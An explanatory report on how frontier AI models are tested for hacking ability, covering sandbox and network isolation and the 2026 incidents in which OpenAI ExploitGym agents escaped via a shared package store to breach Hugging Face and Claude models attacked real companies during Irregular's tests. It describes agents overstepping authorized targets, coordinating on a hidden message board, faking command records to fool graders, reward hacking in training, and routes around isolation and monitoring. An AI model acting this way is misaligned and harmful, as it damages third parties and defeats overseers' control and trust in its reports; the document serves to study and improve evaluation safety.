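# Network limits, isolated environments and government testing for AI models that can hack

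## Cyber evaluations and isolation

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI companies and a handful of outside firms, nonprofits and government institutes run these tests on the companies' most capable models before release. The tester gives the model a practice system to attack and usually switches off the filters that would stop the public from using the model to hack. The attack runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems.

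So the safety of the exercise depends mostly on the isolation. In 2026, models acted on real systems outside the exercise in tests set up by OpenAI, Anthropic, a contractor of both companies, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

### Why the filters come off

Developers test models before release to decide how to release them. In its August 2026 technical report on its own incident, OpenAI says it measures a model's underlying capabilities to design suitable safeguards. It also uses the results to rate the model's risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, develop working attacks on previously unknown weaknesses ("zero-days") in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened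 targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". In August 2026, an upcoming model, Astra, did well enough in OpenAI's early tests that the company could not rule out a Critical rating.

Released models have cyber safeguards, which are filters and monitoring that block hacking requests. Classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous use and stop it, do much of the blocking. If a classifier is running during a test, a failed task could mean either that the model couldn't break in or that it could have but the classifier stopped it partway through. The score then mostly measures the classifier. A developer also has to test the model without the filter to find out how strong the filter needs to be, because some people will try to get around it after release, and anyone who succeeds can use the model's full ability.

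Testers differ in how many safeguards they remove. The runs in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had no classifiers and none of the usual misuse monitoring, but the models kept their safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic also sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. In the July 2026 tests that led to a break-in at another company, OpenAI (2026) ran its models without the production classifiers and with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

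Testing a model without its safeguards has two drawbacks. The scores describe a model that the public never gets, a caveat that AISI attaches to its results. More seriously, the missing safeguards may be the ones that would have caught a test going wrong. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did in the incidents it reported. It writes that testing without them is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

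### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Most cyber evaluations take one of two forms. The simpler is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Security professionals competed in these tasks long before anyone gave them to AI models.

In a hypothetical evaluation, a tester sets up a machine that hosts the website of a fictional bakery. The tester deliberately gives a staff login a weak password and stores a line of random characters, called the flag, in a file that only staff can open. The tester then tells the model that it is taking part in a security exercise, gives it the machine's address, and asks for the flag without saying how to get it. The model writes a command, a control program runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to try next. After dozens of rounds, the model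 gets past the login, opens the file and submits the flag. A second program compares the submission with the stored flag and gives a score of one if they match and zero if they don't. If the model finds the flag in six of ten runs, its success rate is 60%.

The prompt should also state the scope, meaning the targets and actions that the test permits. Here the only permitted target is the bakery's machine. A model that searched another company's server for the flag would be out of scope even if it meant no harm.

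The format's main attraction is automatic scoring. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds its tests, Ghanem (2025) also lists the format's limitations. A single string match cannot distinguish a model that failed at the last step from one that never started, so testers add checkpoints or read the logs to see how far the model got. Public tasks come with human solving times for comparison, but players often post their solutions online, where a model may have seen them. Most tasks use only Linux servers on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other. They contain few false trails and rarely include a defender who might notice the intruder.

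A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines built for practising or measuring attacks. To turn the bakery into one, the tester would add office computers, a payroll database and firewalls between them, and put the flag in the database. The model has to break into the web server, find a staff member's credentials there, use them to reach an office computer, and continue to the payroll database, backtracking from any dead ends. The tester can divide the route into steps and give partial credit, such as five out of eight.

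AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, shows why partial credit matters. The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. A pass-or-fail score would ignore its progress in the other seven. AISI acknowledges that the range was easier than a real network of that size might be, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

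Good results on single tasks do not guarantee good results on a range. *CyScenarioBench*, a set of multi-step scenarios from Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI companies, is based on the observation that models often do well at separate tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests made only of single tasks understate the operational risk. That inference is slightly odd, since a model that can do the separate tasks but cannot combine them would look more dangerous on such tests than it is. Either way, single tasks are a poor guide to the risk. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also suggests that capture-the-flag tasks are nearing saturation, the point at which the best models solve so many that the scores no longer separate them.

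AI models' hacking ability has grown quickly. *Cybench* (2024) is a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that Stanford University researchers took from four competitions. Without hints, the best models at the time solved only tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. Anthropic's own cyber evaluations began with those 40 tasks in February 2025. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately included a way in.

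### Who runs the tests, and what they can see

Developers see the most of their own models because they hold the model itself, can read all of its written reasoning and can change any setting. They also hire outside firms to test them. Anthropic does this because outside partners offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone, and because their assessments are independent. Irregular works for both Anthropic and OpenAI and publishes some of its findings. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though Irregular did not see successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A contractor knows its own machines and network, but the developer may write the prompt, as Anthropic did for tests on Irregular's machines, so neither may know the whole set-up.

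The most important nonprofit here is METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models and has investigated some of the 2026 incidents. What it can examine depends on what a developer agrees to share. For a review of the Anthropic incidents, METR and Anthropic discussed access to all the transcripts and "sampling access" to the models, which would let METR put its own prompts to them. Apollo Research (2026), another outside evaluator, argues that outsiders also need "white-box" access, which shows a model's internal workings as well as its answers, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use.

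Government institutes include AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off the developers' classifiers, which few outsiders can do. But its time and access are limited. Ghanem describes having little time before a release to learn as much as possible. In a separate study of whether models would sabotage safety research, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. A gap like that would make an incident harder to investigate, because the written reasoning is the best evidence of whether a model believed it was still in a simulation.

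These arrangements are hard to compare from outside because companies and testers report them inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes describing them in terms of access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper notes that its account of current practice relies on public information and may not match what companies actually grant.

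### The two boundaries of a sandbox

A model under test usually runs on the developer's servers, outside the sandbox, and only its commands go in. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, explains this design for Inspect, the institute's free testing framework. Inspect also runs outside the sandbox, where it receives the model's request to run code and sends the command in. AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt the same sandboxing tools, so a good part of the field uses this layout.

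AISI's protocol separately covers which tools the model may use, host isolation, and network isolation. Host isolation separates a sandbox from the physical or virtual machine it runs on. Network isolation limits which machines and internet addresses the sandbox can reach.

Evaluators usually isolate the host with either containers or virtual machines. A container is lightweight and quick to start, but it normally shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a model escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. AISI offers virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the documentation for its testing platform Hawk, warns that a sandbox may have no kernel boundary unless someone requests one.

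Hawk restricts network access more tightly. By default, a sandbox can reach only the other machines in its own exercise and an internal service that looks up addresses. Users must request any further access. For cyber evaluations, METR requires the agent to stay off the public internet unless the terms of the test explicitly allow it.

The two boundaries restrict different things, and one can be secure while the other is open. If the bakery exercise runs in a well-built virtual machine with unrestricted internet access, the model cannot reach the tester's own servers but can reach nearly every website. The network boundary also depends on the virtual machine, because a model that breaks out to the host gains whatever connections the host has.

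### What a test needs from outside

The safest network rule would be to allow nothing. Testers often allow something, for reasons that are mostly sensible.

Access to the model is the easiest need to meet, because the sandbox doesn't have to connect to the developer's servers itself. In Hawk, a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all the calls to the model, and the sandbox contains neither the access key nor the address. The sandbox still has a channel for commands, and AISI acknowledged in 2025 that an agent might in future use it to attack Inspect itself.

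Software packages make isolation harder. Programmers and attackers build on ready-made code from public registries, so a model that cannot install a common tool may fail for reasons unrelated to skill. Evaluators can let the sandbox reach only a list of permitted sites. They can also do as OpenAI did and use an internal store that fetches packages for the sandbox, so that it never contacts the registry directly. Both approaches leave at least a narrow opening. METR points out that some of its network settings do not stop a sandbox from sending data to a permitted site, and the software that runs an internal store may have flaws.

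Internet access also makes an evaluation more realistic, since a human attacker can search for documentation and pick up new tools partway through. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that the institute had left internet access open for this reason, and that doing so had been common practice in evaluating frontier models. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

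### Escape, mistake and permission

A test can therefore reach the real world in three ways, all of which occurred in 2026.

An escape occurs when a model gets past a working barrier that the tester set up. For example, OpenAI's models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The remedy is a stronger barrier or several independent ones.

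A model needs no such skill to use a connection left open by mistake. The tester believes that the sandbox is sealed and often tells the model so. This happened in tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic and OpenAI. Checking the connections before the run might have helped, but making the sandbox harder to break out of would not have. The prompts in those tests also wrongly described the model as having no internet access, so it could easily treat a real system as part of the exercise.

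When a tester deliberately gives a model internet access to download tools, the model can use it for something else even though the network works exactly as configured. This happened in AISI's July 2026 tests, which *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses alongside the Irregular case. AISI does not count the incident as an escape because it found that no agent had tried to break out of its virtual machine.

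The categories can overlap. OpenAI deliberately gave its sandbox access to the store for software packages, and its models turned that narrow permission into general access to the internet. This still counts as an escape because the models had to exploit a previously unknown flaw in the store's software.

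## OpenAI's escaped test and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, some of the models being tested escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI worked out what had happened nine days after the first breach. It published a technical report on August 26, the same day that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on what the models were trying to get.

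Two models took part in the incident. An internal research model was responsible for most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, had a small role. The internal model was about the size of Sol. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, and had no plan to release it. Both accounts use "agent" for a single run of a model with its own task and tools.

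ExploitGym was new at the time. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, dates its paper to May 11, 2026. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks identifies a weakness in real software, and the agent has to build a working attack on that weakness and retrieve a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

### The environment as designed

OpenAI ran each agent's commands in a separate container and controlled the container's network access from outside. The rules varied by task. Some agents could fetch web pages through a central cache that enforced limits. The ExploitGym agents had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended each of them to work alone.

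They could still install software from OpenAI's internal package store, which ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product. OpenAI intended the store to limit direct outside connections and make installations more reliable.

In such a design, the network rule stops the sandbox from connecting to the internet directly, but not from getting another machine to connect for it. Artifactory has to connect to the internet to fetch packages, and it acts on requests from the sandbox. So the sandbox stays isolated only if Artifactory rejects every request except the intended kind.

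Sharing the store adds a separate problem. OpenAI had otherwise separated the agents from each other, but many of the sandboxes relied on one Artifactory service and one set of login details. As Wijk and colleagues point out, Artifactory is not designed to keep its users' activity apart. If thirty runs of the bakery exercise fetched their tools from one store, one run could leave a note there and the other twenty-nine could read it without hacking anything.

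### The warnings before July

The first signs appeared in training runs rather than cyber tests. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not access. OpenAI had unintentionally set an unsolvable task, meaning one that a fault in the design or setup makes impossible to complete in the intended way. The agent tried and failed to get the files through Artifactory, but it left a file there. On May 12, another agent, missing a protein database file, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Over the following days, more agents found these kinds of notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board.

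By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed unauthorized internet access from a research sandbox. OpenAI describes no action in response, and the agents kept reaching the internet this way through June.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep (a systematic search for services that accept connections) inside the research environment. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

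OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One guess is that a hacking evaluation produces traffic that looks like hacking, so people who see the alerts learn to expect them. But the target in ExploitGym is a practice program, and this traffic was on OpenAI's own research network. That difference should have been reason enough to stop the run, whatever the model was trying to do.

The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on July 4. On July 5 responders investigated another alert and this time found an unauthorized administrator account and add-ons that could run commands. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' login details. Over July 5 and 6 OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaw it had found and restricted the requests that agents could make.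 It reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

Two days is quick for a repair of that size, and the repair was reasonable if the problem was a flaw in one piece of software. But the design stayed the same, so sandboxes could still send requests to a shared service with its own outside connection, and that service could have other flaws. OpenAI had also trained the internal research model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. The rebuild deleted the messages but did not remove whatever the model had learned from them.

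According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had named it in connection with the June 27 alert. In its August technical report, OpenAI writes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter summary from the same month, replaces "could" with "should", which is fairer given the facts in the technical report.

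### From the restart to the break-in

The new service contained the agents only briefly. The earliest run in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet at 00:06 on July 8, when they opened a bug-tracking page for an open-source project. Later that day they found a new way to leave each other notes in Artifactory.

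On July 9 one agent, and then another, broke out of its sandbox and gained full control of the virtual machine the sandbox ran on. The second agent tried to reach the internet from there, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. It then got around the controls through Artifactory, which they allowed as an exception for software packages.

On the same day, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running for a related benchmark called CyberGym. The application did not require a login. This gave the agents a base outside OpenAI's network, with much freer access to the internet. Modal has confirmed that its own platform stayed secure.

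On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to the message board. Early on July 11, an agent used a flaw in Hugging Face's software to get secrets from one of the company's servers. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a server for the first time. In under 13 hours, the agents went from having access to one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services.

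By July 13 the models had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and had full control of at least one. They had obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The internal research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the attacks on another server, and some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

OpenAI did not notice any of this, and the attack may have faded partly by luck. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every one the investigators identified as a main coordinator. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think some outside process probably killed the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

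### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know which model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

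The alert that led OpenAI to the answer was about its own internal systems, not Hugging Face. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity with Artifactory's access rights, because agents were now breaking into those systems. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later, according to OpenAI's timeline. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine in the cluster that hosted Artifactory.

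In a separate run on the same day, a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to make itself an administrator, so it did not have to repeat the original break-in. The model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service, so the link to OpenAI would probably have become known anyway. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. It has since rebuilt the test environment and extended its monitoring, and regulators have begun asking questions.

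### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They read a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' commands and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

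Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and roughly 95% of those were runs of the internal research model.

The main board began when an agent left a message asking for ideas in a store it had noticed other agents using. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the weakness it was supposed to use could not expose the flag. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger compute budget. It took over the first agent's notes and eventually sent other agents hundreds of assignments.

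The agents developed conventions for coordinating their work. They could ask others to hold off on an action, or veto it, and some agents owned particular jobs. Toward the end, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, a few signed their messages cryptographically. Some agents with little budget left gave up their own chance of passing to run a risky experiment for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group got further than a single agent would have, even one that ran for a very long time.

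The agents were also often disorganized. They overwrote each other's work and built confident theories on very little data. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

The test's limits on authorized targets did little to restrain the agents, which is the most worrying finding for anyone who writes test instructions. The transcripts contain many passages in which an agent notes that Hugging Face is not an authorized target and then carries on. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few agents declined. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over whether it had permission, then went ahead because it took a post on the unauthorized board as authorization. The post came from an agent it didn't know and said "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

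Outsiders cannot easily judge how clearly the instructions set out the scope, because OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. However, Wijk and colleagues confirm that the instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness.

Agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in this, and about 7% of the transcripts contain commands or results that an agent had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning shows that these fakes were aimed at the grading program, not at human readers. Still, the transcripts are the main evidence in the case, and the investigators can't rule out subtler fakes, though they looked for them and found none.

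### The part played by unsolvable tasks

OpenAI reviewed its results and found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40% of the tasks the named weakness cannot produce the flag. The developers didn't include such tasks on purpose, as it is often difficult to tell whether a weakness can be exploited at all. Some of the unsolved tasks may also just be very hard.

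An agent with an unsolvable task can't finish, so it runs through the legitimate approaches and still has budget left. These agents rarely gave up. Because the test was about attacking software, a natural next step was to look for another version of the target program or for published instructions on how to attack it, and both searches led to the package store. There they found the other agents, many of them stuck for the same reason.

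OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the more reasoning they did, and it had let some of them reason far more than its products allow. This makes the 93% figure a little harder to interpret, because agents with unsolvable tasks keep going longest, and the numbers don't show how much of the effect came from the impossible tasks and how much from the longer runs. The distinction may not matter much to a tester, since removing the broken tasks would also have removed most of the long, hopeless runs.

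Unsolvable tasks had also caused problems earlier, during training. OpenAI found that the research model increasingly probed its surroundings when a tool was missing or broken, and that training sometimes rewarded this. Those rewards taught the model to respond to a blocked task by breaking into something. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and got full credit. In another, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time stamp, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

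### What the agents were after

In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI explained the break-in as an attempt to steal test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. The technical report gives the same explanation. The agents had guessed that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym's answers and went there to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading program worked, and only secondarily to get the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed a correct flag would not be enough, because they had read the ExploitGym paper, in which the grader also checks how the agent got the flag. So they set out to make a flag they already had look legitimate.

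The evidence for this is decent but not conclusive. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It marked 97 of them as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Asked for one main motive, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since a record of someone else's attempt could serve either purpose. The order of events is stronger evidence, because by July 11 the agents had been able to produce flags for more than two days, so hunting for flags would have made little sense.

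OpenAI's shorter summary largely reaches the same conclusion. It acknowledges that thoughts about the grader kept some agents working on Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. It adds that these agents were wrong about the grader, because OpenAI used its own version, which checked only the flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated on the first night. OpenAI would then have had a badly inflated score, and quite possibly there would have been no break-in.

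### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the later break-in at OpenAI itself. Nearly all the material the investigators saw dates from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had handled the incident.

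OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It limited the investigators to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They state at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

The investigators also couldn't run the internal research model. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers had no access either. This prevented the most useful experiments, such as giving the model the same tasks without the message board. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

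Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow. Some argued the inquiry should not count as independent, because OpenAI chose the dates, could cut the text, supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing and would decide whether to invite anyone back. They wanted something closer to an air accident investigation, which the airline cannot refuse or edit.

Wijk and colleagues had already conceded part of this in a footnote. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders. They say these concerns affected their judgment in drafting and editing, but they still stand by their conclusions on the questions they had agreed to answer. They took no payment beyond the computing credits and regard OpenAI's openness with its data as a good precedent.

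Their confidence has some support. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked. After they complained of gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple text search, some of which they already had. They then tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to their authors, and from this they estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Hiding much of the board's activity from a check like that would be hard.

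So the account of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13 looks fairly solid. The critics have a stronger case about everything else. There is only OpenAI's word for what its staff knew, and why they decided as they did, in May, on June 27 and on July 5, when people could still have prevented the break-in.

### Whether it was an outlier

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. It also argues that its products would behave differently. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when models run with the system prompt and control software that customers get, instead of the bare setup for research models.

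That is a large effect for changes as simple as better instructions and a different control program, and it suggests that the bare setup was a poor choice. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the starting rate nor the name of the model it tested. A hundredfold drop also means less when the number of runs is very large. As a crude estimate, it would reduce the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face to about seven. Seven agents could not have built the same organization, but only one was needed to start the message board and one to find the logins.

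The word "outlier" fits badly with the rest of OpenAI's evidence. In May, agents had improvised message boards and reached the internet in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. Probing of the surroundings and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication both became more common during training. A second internal model broke into Artifactory on July 19. The July attack was unusual in scale, but most of its elements had been present for two months. OpenAI's summary calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems more accurate.

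Before the incident, OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The test did not require leaving them off, because a monitor that only reads does not spoil a measurement of hacking ability the way a blocking filter does. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, although the company had by then improved its monitoring with knowledge of this case. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 the staff had one, traced it to the right evaluation, and let the run continue.

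## Tests run by Irregular with internet access left open

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic began the search on July 23, found transcripts in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems, and a fourth turned up in August.

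All four Anthropic incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks that Irregular built. They were not escapes, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* has a correction on this point. By September 18, OpenAI, Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins during Irregular's tests.

### Two beliefs about one environment

Anthropic wrote the prompts for its tests, and Irregular built the machines. In every prompt, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic calls the cause a misunderstanding with its contractor in one passage and a misconfiguration in another. A misconfiguration would mean that both sides wanted a sealed environment and somebody got a setting wrong, whereas a misunderstanding would mean that they had different ideas of what the environment should be, and Irregular may have set it up as it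 intended.

Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available". It also defends controlled internet access as "at times critical" to a realistic test, since real attackers use the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the evaluations typically had internet access. According to that person, the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run. If so, a developer that assumed isolation and a contractor that assumed access could have worked together for months without noticing the mismatch. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup with its customers.

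Someone could have discovered the open internet access by trying to reach an outside address before the run. Anthropic lists this kind of check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The check would have needed some care, because the opening was not always in the same place. In one test, the model's own container had a direct connection. In another, the connection ran through the practice machines that the model was supposed to attack, so checking only the sandbox might well have missed it.

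Two other mistakes made the open connection more dangerous. For one evaluation, Irregular invented a company whose name matched a real internet domain. Irregular usually checks for such overlaps, but its check missed this little-known domain. Because people register new domains all the time, a safe name can also become unsafe later, so Irregular has concluded that it should recheck names before each run.

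Anthropic's prompts also never stated which systems the model could attack or limited where it could look for the flag, according to the company's longer September analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Irregular points out that the instructions for the evaluation with the unlucky name did include the target's internal addresses. But an address only gives a model a place to start. In the bakery exercise, the model would have the practice machine's address and the bakery's name, and could then discover that a real bakery with that name has a website. Because the prompt also said there was no internet access, the model could easily mistake that website for part of the exercise.

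### The four Anthropic incidents

The oldest incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It realized it could not finish and tried to end the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times. Between these attempts, it gained administrator access to an outside party's machine, changed some settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model had used up its budget.

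Claude Opus 4.7 caused what Anthropic in July called the most serious impact. In four separate runs of one evaluation, it failed to get the flag from its practice target, came across the real company with nearly the same name and attacked it instead. Across these runs, the model obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user account. The model recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but this never led it to stop.

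Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. PyPI removed it in under an hour, but 15 outside systems had installed it by then. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages on purpose to inspect them. One leaked login details, which the model used to get into that company's live database. Mythos 5 did not stop on its own, and was preparing another package when the session timed out.

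The fourth model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model looked for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It eventually recognized that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped without prompting. It was the only one of the four to do so.

Two of these tasks became impossible to complete partway through, much like the broken tasks in ExploitGym. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model made about 1,800 unsuccessful attempts at its proper target before it looked elsewhere. The runs were also long, each involving 10 to 34 hours of active work.

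### What the searches found and missed

In its first search, Anthropic used AI agents to check 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The agents found six runs that made up three incidents. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that the first search had missed. That set included the January incident.

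Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The wider scan is better designed than the first search. To choose the 141,006 runs for the first search, Anthropic had to know which tests could reach the internet, and it had already been wrong about that. The wider scan doesn't depend on that knowledge because it looks for traces of the internet in the transcripts themselves. Finding the four known cases again is a reasonable check, though an easier one than finding a case that nobody has described. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and in some of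 these transcripts another Claude model argues at length that everything around it is simulated. One of Anthropic's monitors was later misled by that reasoning in a test.

The result also does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic disclosed some in October. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* that agents had meddled with government sites during testing. Two sources told The New York Times, which Willison quotes, that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. Southern (2026) adds in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

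Anthropic contacted the three organizations from its July report and reached two of them, which had not detected anything either. The transcript of Opus 4.7's attack shows that the model found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" in the real company's system. Anthropic suspects that other AI models had left them there. Someone reading the transcript at the time could have learned that this was not the first break-in.

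Irregular gives several reasons why nobody noticed the incidents. It runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The logs are full of attacks because attacking is the task, and existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate attacks. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

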